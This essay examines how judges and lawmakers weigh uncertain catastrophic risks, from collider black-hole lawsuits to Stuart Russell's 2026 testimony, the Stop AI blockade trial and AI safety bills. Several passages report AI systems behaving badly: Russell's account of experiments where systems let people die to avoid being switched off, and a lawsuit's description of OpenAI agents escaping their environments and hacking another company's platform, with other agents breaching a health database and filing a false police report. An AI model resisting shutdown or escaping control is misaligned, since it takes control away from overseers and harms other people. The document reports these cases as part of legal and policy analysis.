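This standard is fairly low in one way, because the complainant doesn't have to prove that a disaster is likely or that most scientists agree with her. The WTO's Appellate Body similarly let governments rely on respectable work by a minority of scientists. But the rule against contradicting established knowledge is awkward at the frontier of physics. In 1999, established knowledge implied that no collider could make a black hole, but by 2001 respected theorists thought the LHC might make one every second.

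### Examining the laboratory instead of the physics

Johnson thinks judges could do more than this without claiming expertise in physics. He starts from the courts' old power to stop dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. In a 1946 case, a railroad in Kentucky wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the tracks. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused to intervene because a deadly landslide would require an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

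The judges can't have meant this literally, since running trains is a gamble with human life. Landslides are also a familiar danger, whereas a judge in an LHC case would have to decide whether the danger was real enough to take seriously. The usual tools don't help much with that. The *Daubert* factors favor theories that scientists can test, but the only decisive test of Rössler's theory would be the destruction of the Earth. General acceptance is also little help when the people who accept the safety argument are the ones running the experiment.

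Weighing costs against benefits is no easier. Judge Richard Posner tried it for RHIC. He put the scientific benefits at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of disaster over ten years at one in a million and the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000) = −$0.1 billion.

Posner therefore doubted that RHIC was worth running. Johnson valued each life at $35,000 instead of Posner's $50,000 and assumed slightly larger benefits. With those equally arbitrary numbers, RHIC had a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

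Johnson would have the judge examine the people and the institution behind the safety claim. The judge would ask how new the theory is, how often it has changed, and how many steps in the safety argument could contain an unnoticed mistake. The judge would also ask whether colleagues punish doubt, and who would lose money or a career if the collider were found unsafe. Judges are used to such questions, and lawyers could look for the answers in CERN's internal documents, as they did in Monsanto's.

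Johnson found many reasons for concern at CERN. Physicists' grounds for ruling out danger had changed over time. They said in 1999 that no collider could make black holes, in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 that white dwarfs proved them harmless. The claims also became stronger as they moved up the organization. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the five reviewers found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's scientific policy committee said that "any possibility" of danger had been excluded. John Ellis, one of the reviewers, called the critics "nuts". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a later chapter by Johnson (2017), quotes Ellis as calling the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

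Johnson's claim that CERN abandoned the evaporation argument is less damaging than it looks, because the 2008 review still begins its case with Hawking radiation and uses the argument from stars as a backup. A careful engineer would also add a second line of defense after someone questioned the first. The conflicts of interest are harder to excuse. Johnson points out that there would have been a scandal if a drug company had relied on a panel of its own employees to show that a drug was safe.

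Physicists can also have unusual ideas about which risks are acceptable. The RHIC reviewers first said that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was at most one in 5,000, and that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticized their paper, they revised the figure and stopped offering an opinion on how much risk was acceptable. It was sensible to stop, because that decision belongs to politicians, as the judges held in the virginiamycin case.

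The main objection to Johnson's approach is that it could let any alarm stop research. Nearly every large laboratory is close-knit, heavily invested in its project and impatient with outsiders, whether or not the project is dangerous, so a judge who looks for these signs will usually find them. They are good reasons to discount the laboratory's assurances, but not evidence that a collider would create a black hole. Johnson accepts that if judges halted whatever they couldn't understand, "frivolous objectors" could block any sufficiently complicated science. He trusts judges to tell serious cases from silly ones once they have heard the evidence, but does not say how strong the warning signs would have to be.

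His questions seem more useful for deciding whether to require an independent review than for deciding whether to stop an experiment. Kent recommended that scientists with no stake in an experiment assess its risks well in advance, against limits everyone has already agreed on. A laboratory facing a frivolous complaint would then lose some time and money, but not its research program.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

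A safety report can be mistaken even if everyone involved is honest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, three philosophers at Oxford, worked out what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A judge or regulator needs P(X), the probability all things considered:

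P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

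A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. An important paper on RHIC's safety reached its conclusion in about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2007, one of the LHC's own magnet units failed in a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, an error that four engineering reviews had missed.

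The three authors imagined a society that would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as final.

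A critic could object that P(X|not A) is mostly guesswork, and the three authors largely concede this. The table keeps the example's first two numbers, one in a billion and one in a thousand, and changes only P(X|not A).

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
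| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The formula's answer varies by a factor of 100,000, so a judge can't use it to decide whether the risk is high enough, given the stakes, to justify acting. A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't create a danger. Even if astronomers had misjudged all eight white dwarfs, black holes would still have to form, survive, lose their charge and grow. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, makes a similar point about lotteries. If someone misunderstands how a lottery works, that doesn't raise his friend's chance of winning, because the mistake is just as likely to favor anyone else.

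Mistakes in expert safety assessments sometimes hide a real danger, but not always. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 2005, five years after RHIC had started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

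Even so, the formula is useful for deciding what to ask for next. If the second term is the larger one, an independent argument for safety is worth far more than another decimal place in the official estimate. Three arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing have a one-in-a-million chance of all failing if they are independent, and a higher chance if they share an assumption. The 2008 review's arguments about decay, electric charge and dense stars are partly independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

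They reject the complaint that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause disaster than not dropping it, and the two fears cancel out. This answer works less well for colliders, because physicists had described a mechanism, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies similar reasoning to AI, considers the worry that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, but replies that this has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". A judge hearing testimony about AI extinction therefore faces a different problem from Gillmor's, because some of the field's leading researchers give estimates that would matter even without a formula that accounts for flawed arguments.

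## Testimony about AI catastrophe in two 2026 trials

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied AI for nearly fifty years and co-wrote its standard textbook. He thinks AI could lead to human extinction. In 2026 he gave expert evidence in two trials in the San Francisco area, one over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business and the other over a blockade of the company's front door. Russell was plainly an expert on the technology he feared, whereas physicists could say that the collider's critics lacked credentials in the field. The judge in the trial over OpenAI's restructuring still stopped him from telling the jury about catastrophe.

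### Four opinions in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it to build a business that enriched them. He didn't have to prove that AI is dangerous, but both sides said OpenAI was founded to develop advanced AI safely for humanity's benefit, and Musk's lawyers wanted Russell to explain why that purpose mattered.

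At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyers accepted Russell's credentials but argued that his opinions were only personal views, according to Local News Matters. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled twelve days later in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). One of Russell's opinions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks.

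| Russell's proposed opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | Based only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
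| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addresses them | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

Under Rule 702, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether each opinion was reliable and would help the jury. OpenAI pointed out that Russell had not examined its safety practices. The judge answered that AI's power and risks were still directly related to Musk's theory of the case.

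On the companies' incentives, she accepted Russell's long experience in the field and his evidence of massive private investment in AI. This was fairly generous, because a computer scientist isn't necessarily an expert on what motivates companies and governments. The Supreme Court also held in *Joiner* that judges need not accept a conclusion on the expert's word alone. But Russell had worked on AI policy, and OpenAI's lawyers could easily challenge the claim on cross-examination.

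### Other people's numbers

In summarizing his opinion, Russell claimed only that the risks "could become potentially catastrophic". But he supported this with other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI objected that these estimates were hearsay and that he had not analyzed them himself.

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof that it is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. An expert may rely on hearsay if others in the field reasonably would, as a doctor relies on a colleague's test results, but must add some judgment of their own. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter" for hearsay. Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion, so nobody in court could defend them.

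She applied the same principle to press articles. She allowed testimony about an article on AI regulation that two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had written for *The Economist*, because the lawyers had been able to question them about their own words. She excluded testimony quoting a *Wall Street Journal* article because no witness had written it.

OpenAI's lawyer had described Russell's evidence differently at the March hearing. He said that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3% a year over a ten-year period, without any scientific basis. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said they cited industry leaders' estimates simply to show that there was a risk. The judge's order mentions no yearly estimate and doesn't attribute any probability to Russell, so the 1 to 3% remains OpenAI's account of his view. Over ten years, those rates would add up to

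1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

The second figure is close to the 25% that Russell, under oath in December 2025, attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu. OpenAI's lawyer may therefore have been restating other people's forecasts as a yearly rate.

PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes from that earlier questioning. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He said he didn't know how Acemoglu had reached 25%, except as a best guess. Russell preferred to start from the risk that people would reasonably accept, which he put at about one in 100 million a year. He said nothing he had heard from company executives or other experts suggested AI was anywhere near that safe. If the true risk were 1% a year,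 it would be a million times the acceptable level.

Russell's argument doesn't require a precise estimate, because it puts the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe enough. It would fit a statute like the one on food additives, which requires the manufacturer to prove safety. But Musk's side had to show that Russell's opinion was reliable, so the lack of a good estimate counted against it.

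Gonzalez Rogers did not object to numbers just because they were uncertain. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, attributed between 50% and 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The range was wide, there was no standard method for calculating it, and OpenAI called it unreliable. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that she didn't have to agree with the estimate and found that Wazzan had adequately explained it, in part by Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding. The defense could cross-examine Wazzan on each step of his calculation, which it could not do with Russell because other people had made the calculations he cited.

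Her other reason was the risk of unfair prejudice. A federal judge may exclude relevant evidence if that risk substantially outweighs the evidence's value. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. This problem is hard to avoid because human extinction would affect every potential juror, whereas a court in a Roundup case can excuse jurors who have used the product.

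She was right to exclude the numbers, because jurors would probably have given them more weight than Russell himself was willing to give them. It is less clear why she excluded the whole opinion, since she found it unfairly prejudicial only "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". Without giving any percentages, Russell could have explained how an AI system might cause a catastrophe and described experiments in which, as he said under oath, systems let people die to avoid being switched off. The best defense of the broader exclusion is that this testimony would have added little to the "substantial risks" she had already let him discuss, and that the trial was about what OpenAI had promised its donors.

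### What the jury heard

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised the matter again on April 30, before the jurors came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he wanted the jury to hear about scientifically accepted risks, including extinction. "We all could die because of AI," he told the judge. She replied that Russell could discuss the risks she had found credible. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, though she thought a federal court might one day hold such a trial. She also found it ironic that Musk was building his own AI company despite these risks.

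In March she had mainly objected to the source of Russell's figures. Her point in April was about relevance and would have applied even if he had calculated every figure himself. It is also the stronger reason for keeping extinction out of this trial, because a jury can decide whether Altman broke a promise to a donor without knowing whether the chance of extinction is 25% or one in a billion.

Russell testified on May 4, at $5,000 an hour. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who become emotionally attached and develop psychosis. He also said the first company to develop AGI would have a growing lead, and that this winner-take-all race was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* adds that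 he discussed cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. As eWeek points out, none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a particular commitment.

The jurors still heard about extinction, because Musk told them that AI might "kill everyone" when he described why he had founded OpenAI. His fear could explain that decision even if the fear was unjustified. The ruling therefore stopped the witness best able to explain the subject from discussing it, while jurors heard about it from a witness with no comparable expertise. That is an odd result, though jurors may find it easier to discount a businessman's fears than a professor's.

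On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that they believed he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before suing. The claim that Microsoft had helped breach the trust failed with the main claim. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

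Musk said he would appeal (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*), but it isn't clear whether he has. An appeal would probably not test the ruling on Russell, because his views on catastrophe had nothing to do with when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans.

### Where the danger is the issue

Gonzalez Rogers's ruling depended on what this jury had to decide, and it doesn't bind other judges. She did not find that an AI catastrophe was unlikely, or that no expert could testify about one. A judge can exclude evidence as prejudicial only if the prejudice outweighs the evidence's value, and the probability of extinction had almost no value in a dispute about a charity. In a lawsuit over whether a company may release a dangerous system, that probability could be the most important fact in the case, though an expert would still need a reliable basis for estimating it.

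She also oversees the federal lawsuits in which families, school districts and states accuse Meta, TikTok and other platforms of harming adolescents' mental health. The alleged injuries have already happened, so experts can examine patients' records and compare teenagers who use the platforms heavily with those who don't, whereas an expert forecasting human extinction has no earlier cases to compare. Experts in the social media cases may still disagree about whether social media made teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spent more time on it, much as the experts on acetaminophen disagreed about genetics. This is an ordinary dispute about causation, and a judge can ask whether each expert has dealt with the alternative explanation.

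### The blockade of OpenAI

Russell's other trial was a criminal case in a California state court. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for forty years, belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI. On February 22, 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* says police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chains.

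Kaufmyn largely didn't dispute what she had done. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided. They must also show that they believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have believed it too. Prosecutors normally have the burden of proof in a criminal trial, but defendants must prove necessity themselves, by a preponderance of the evidence.

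A judge can also act as a gatekeeper by keeping the whole necessity defense from the jury. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* describes the federal rule, which lets defendants present the defense to the jury only if their evidence, read as favorably to them as possible, would establish every element. California judges likewise look for substantial evidence of each element. A defendant with an excellent expert on one element can therefore still lose the defense because she has no evidence on another.

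The imminence requirement was a serious obstacle for Kaufmyn. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, she says AI could plausibly wipe out humanity in one to three years. Even if she is right, a danger that may arrive in three years isn't an emergency in the way a blizzard is. Her best answer is that imminence should depend on how long people have left to prevent a disaster. If a company is about to build something nobody can later control, it would be too late to act an hour before the catastrophe.

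That answer has some support in a case about climate change, another slow danger. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington State overturned the conviction of an activist who had shut a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity to the jury. The Ninth Circuit took a much stricter view in 1991, after protesters obstructed a federal tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that people who break one law to protest a different law or policy can never use the defense, partly because they can always lobby Congress. Neither decision binds a court in San Francisco.

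Kaufmyn also had to show that the blockade could help avert the danger. Chaining a door for a short time does very little to stop a company from training a model, and the sidewalk was a legal place to protest. Courts require both an emergency and the lack of a legal alternative, because if they only weighed the harms, almost anyone with a frightening theory could break the law. For example, if the blockade cost OpenAI $1 million and someone valued the loss from extinction at $500 trillion, any chance of preventing extinction better than one in 500 million would make the blockade worthwhile.

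### What the verdict shows about necessity

When the trial began, Judge Michael Begert had not decided whether to allow the necessity defense, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn's side had subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December. She hoped to call him if Begert allowed the defense.

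Press accounts don't establish what Begert decided. The Israeli news site ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they considered necessity. But that could be a journalist's interpretation of a guilty verdict. Russell's appearance also suggests that they considered it, since an AI researcher's expertise has little bearing on whether somebody trespassed. Begert might still have admitted Russell's testimony for a narrower purpose, such as showing that Kaufmyn was sincere. The reports don't cover what Russell told the jury or whether Begert, like Gonzalez Rogers, stopped him from discussing extinction.

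In June the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She said she was surprised "given the testimony we had" from Russell. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Begert later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, a decision Mishaan attributed to First Amendment issues. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. In August she spoke from jail to Democracy Now!, which described her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development.

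Jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, so Kaufmyn's conviction doesn't show whether they believed Russell's testimony about AI. They may not have considered necessity, in which case the verdict has no bearing on the danger. If they did consider it, they could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted her because she could have protested on the sidewalk.

### A lawsuit that puts the danger at issue

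The kind of trial Gonzalez Rogers imagined may come first in a state court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to freeze development of the most advanced AI, according to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026).

The groups rely partly on past events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The complaint also lists an AI agent that broke into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia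 police.

An expert in this case could therefore study actual failures instead of relying on someone else's estimate of the probability of extinction. The expert would still have to explain how such incidents could lead to a catastrophe. California judges screen expert testimony too, and the state's Supreme Court told them in 2012 to exclude speculative opinions. A hacked database shows that a company temporarily lost control of a system, but it does not show that the company would be unable to regain control of a more powerful one.

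Prejudice should matter less than it did in Musk's case, because judges decide claims under this law without a jury. The groups may have more trouble with standing. Wagner's collider lawsuit required a credible threat of injury, but California's law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property because of the conduct they complain of. Human extinction is a possible future harm, so it has not yet caused any such loss. A group that spent money recovering from a cyberattack could meet the requirement much more easily.

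## AI legislation: what must be shown before government may act

The nonprofits suing five AI companies have to raise their concerns under a law about unfair business practices. Legislators can write rules for AI directly and choose who must prove what, but they have to do so while qualified experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of hundreds.

### How far apart the experts are

Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. More than a third put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or higher.

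The Forecasting Research Institute, which has studied why people disagree, held a tournament in 2022 for experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier contests. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters estimated 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then. The two groups argued at length but barely changed their estimates.

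Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the same institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. The skeptics expected gradual change and thought humanity was fairly resilient. The worried group expected more abrupt change and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. They also pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

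The researchers looked for a question that would be settled by 2030 and whose answer would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point. But over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive.

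Goldman thought a track record might be the best guide for choosing between experts, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament now have a short one. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress. But the institute found little connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction, so the record doesn't show whether 3% is a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.38%.

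### One probability or three numbers

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides part of the disagreement because it mixes up evidence with ignorance. He suggests using three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and how much the expert doesn't know. The probability depends only on the first two:

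probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against).

He then shows that the worried group and the skeptics could, at least mathematically, agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

Lohn made up these numbers as an illustration, and he expects that the real groups also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe. On these numbers, though, neither group would find the evidence strong enough for a government to prove danger or for a company to prove safety. Both groups would therefore agree that whoever has the burden of proof should lose, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

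Lohn also defines a catastrophe's plausibility as 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it, which gives 0.9985 for the worried group. A value this high can reflect a lack of evidence, since someone who knew nothing about a new technology would have to call every disaster fully plausible. High plausibility is a good reason to investigate, but it can't justify a ban by itself.

### California: from reasonable care to disclosure

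In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but they would not have needed permission before releasing a model. The state's attorney general would have had to sue a developer and prove in court that it had been careless, usually after harm had occurred or become imminent.

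Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also thought a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The first objection is a reason to gather more evidence before regulating, but the second would support a broader law.

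The researchers Newsom asked for advice did not tell legislators to wait for injuries. In their final report in June 2025, they pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They mainly recommended making companies disclose more, since companies hold most of the information about their own systems. Lawyers Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold wanted to keep liability as well. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), they argued that insurance could complement clear liability rules but not replace them.

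In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company for breaking these rules but can't stop it from releasing a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar shift from liability to transparency in bills from New York and Michigan. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

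Disclosure laws that leave out near misses have a serious weakness, because near misses are some of the best evidence available about a disaster that has never happened. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally define a safety incident by actual harm, such as an injury. In California, a company that loses control of a model has to report this as a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked another company in July 2026, apparently without injuring anyone.

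### Europe's presumption and its scientific panel

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it must support the argument. Unless the European Commission accepts the argument, the company must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

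The company doesn't need approval before release. The Commission can demand safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal where necessary. The Act gave the Commission these powers from August 2026.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office. If the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk, it can send a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The threshold is low because an alert only starts an inquiry. The low threshold also makes it easier for a divided panel to agree, since a scientist who thinks a model is probably safe may still see reason to suspect a danger.

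Members of the standing panel must be independent of AI companies. As with the breast implant panel, this could exclude some of the people who know most about the subject, because many leading researchers work for the companies or own shares in them. But a standing panel has more time to learn the subject than the breast implant panel did.

The Commission does not have to follow the panel. If judges apply the rule from the virginiamycin case to AI, the Commission could act on a minority's concerns, but it would need to give scientific reasons for finding them convincing.

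### Approval, emergency orders or a court petition

Members of the US Congress have proposed widely different rules for when government may act on AI. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model slowed or shut down, as reported in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Neither bill is law, nor are the proposals below.

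| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Lack of approval before release | A new federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Failing government safety standards, or an unacceptable danger | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary |
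| Anthropic's draft | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge |

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued for acting quickly. He wrote that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and that researchers were now losing control of AI agents. His bill requires approval before a company can release an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this requirement as a full licensing regime.

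*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act in November. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. AI is developing so quickly that this may be too late for the models people are worried about now.

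The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, which the government would license. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines adequate safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the formula that compares the losses from the two possible mistakes, and it has the same problem. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and one who puts it at 0.1% could examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions. A company that can choose its verifier would have an obvious reason to pick the one with the lower estimate.

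Supporters of the bill think private verifiers are better placed to keep up with changes in AI. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law, since methods will change. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that government must set binding standards itself because companies can't be trusted to set their own.

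Unlike California's law, the bill would also require a company to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. But the government could act only on much larger dangers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. That gap is reasonable if officials use the reports to learn which small failures tend to come before large ones. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

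### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a license.

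Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The department would lose the usual deference and have to convince the judge that its experts were right.

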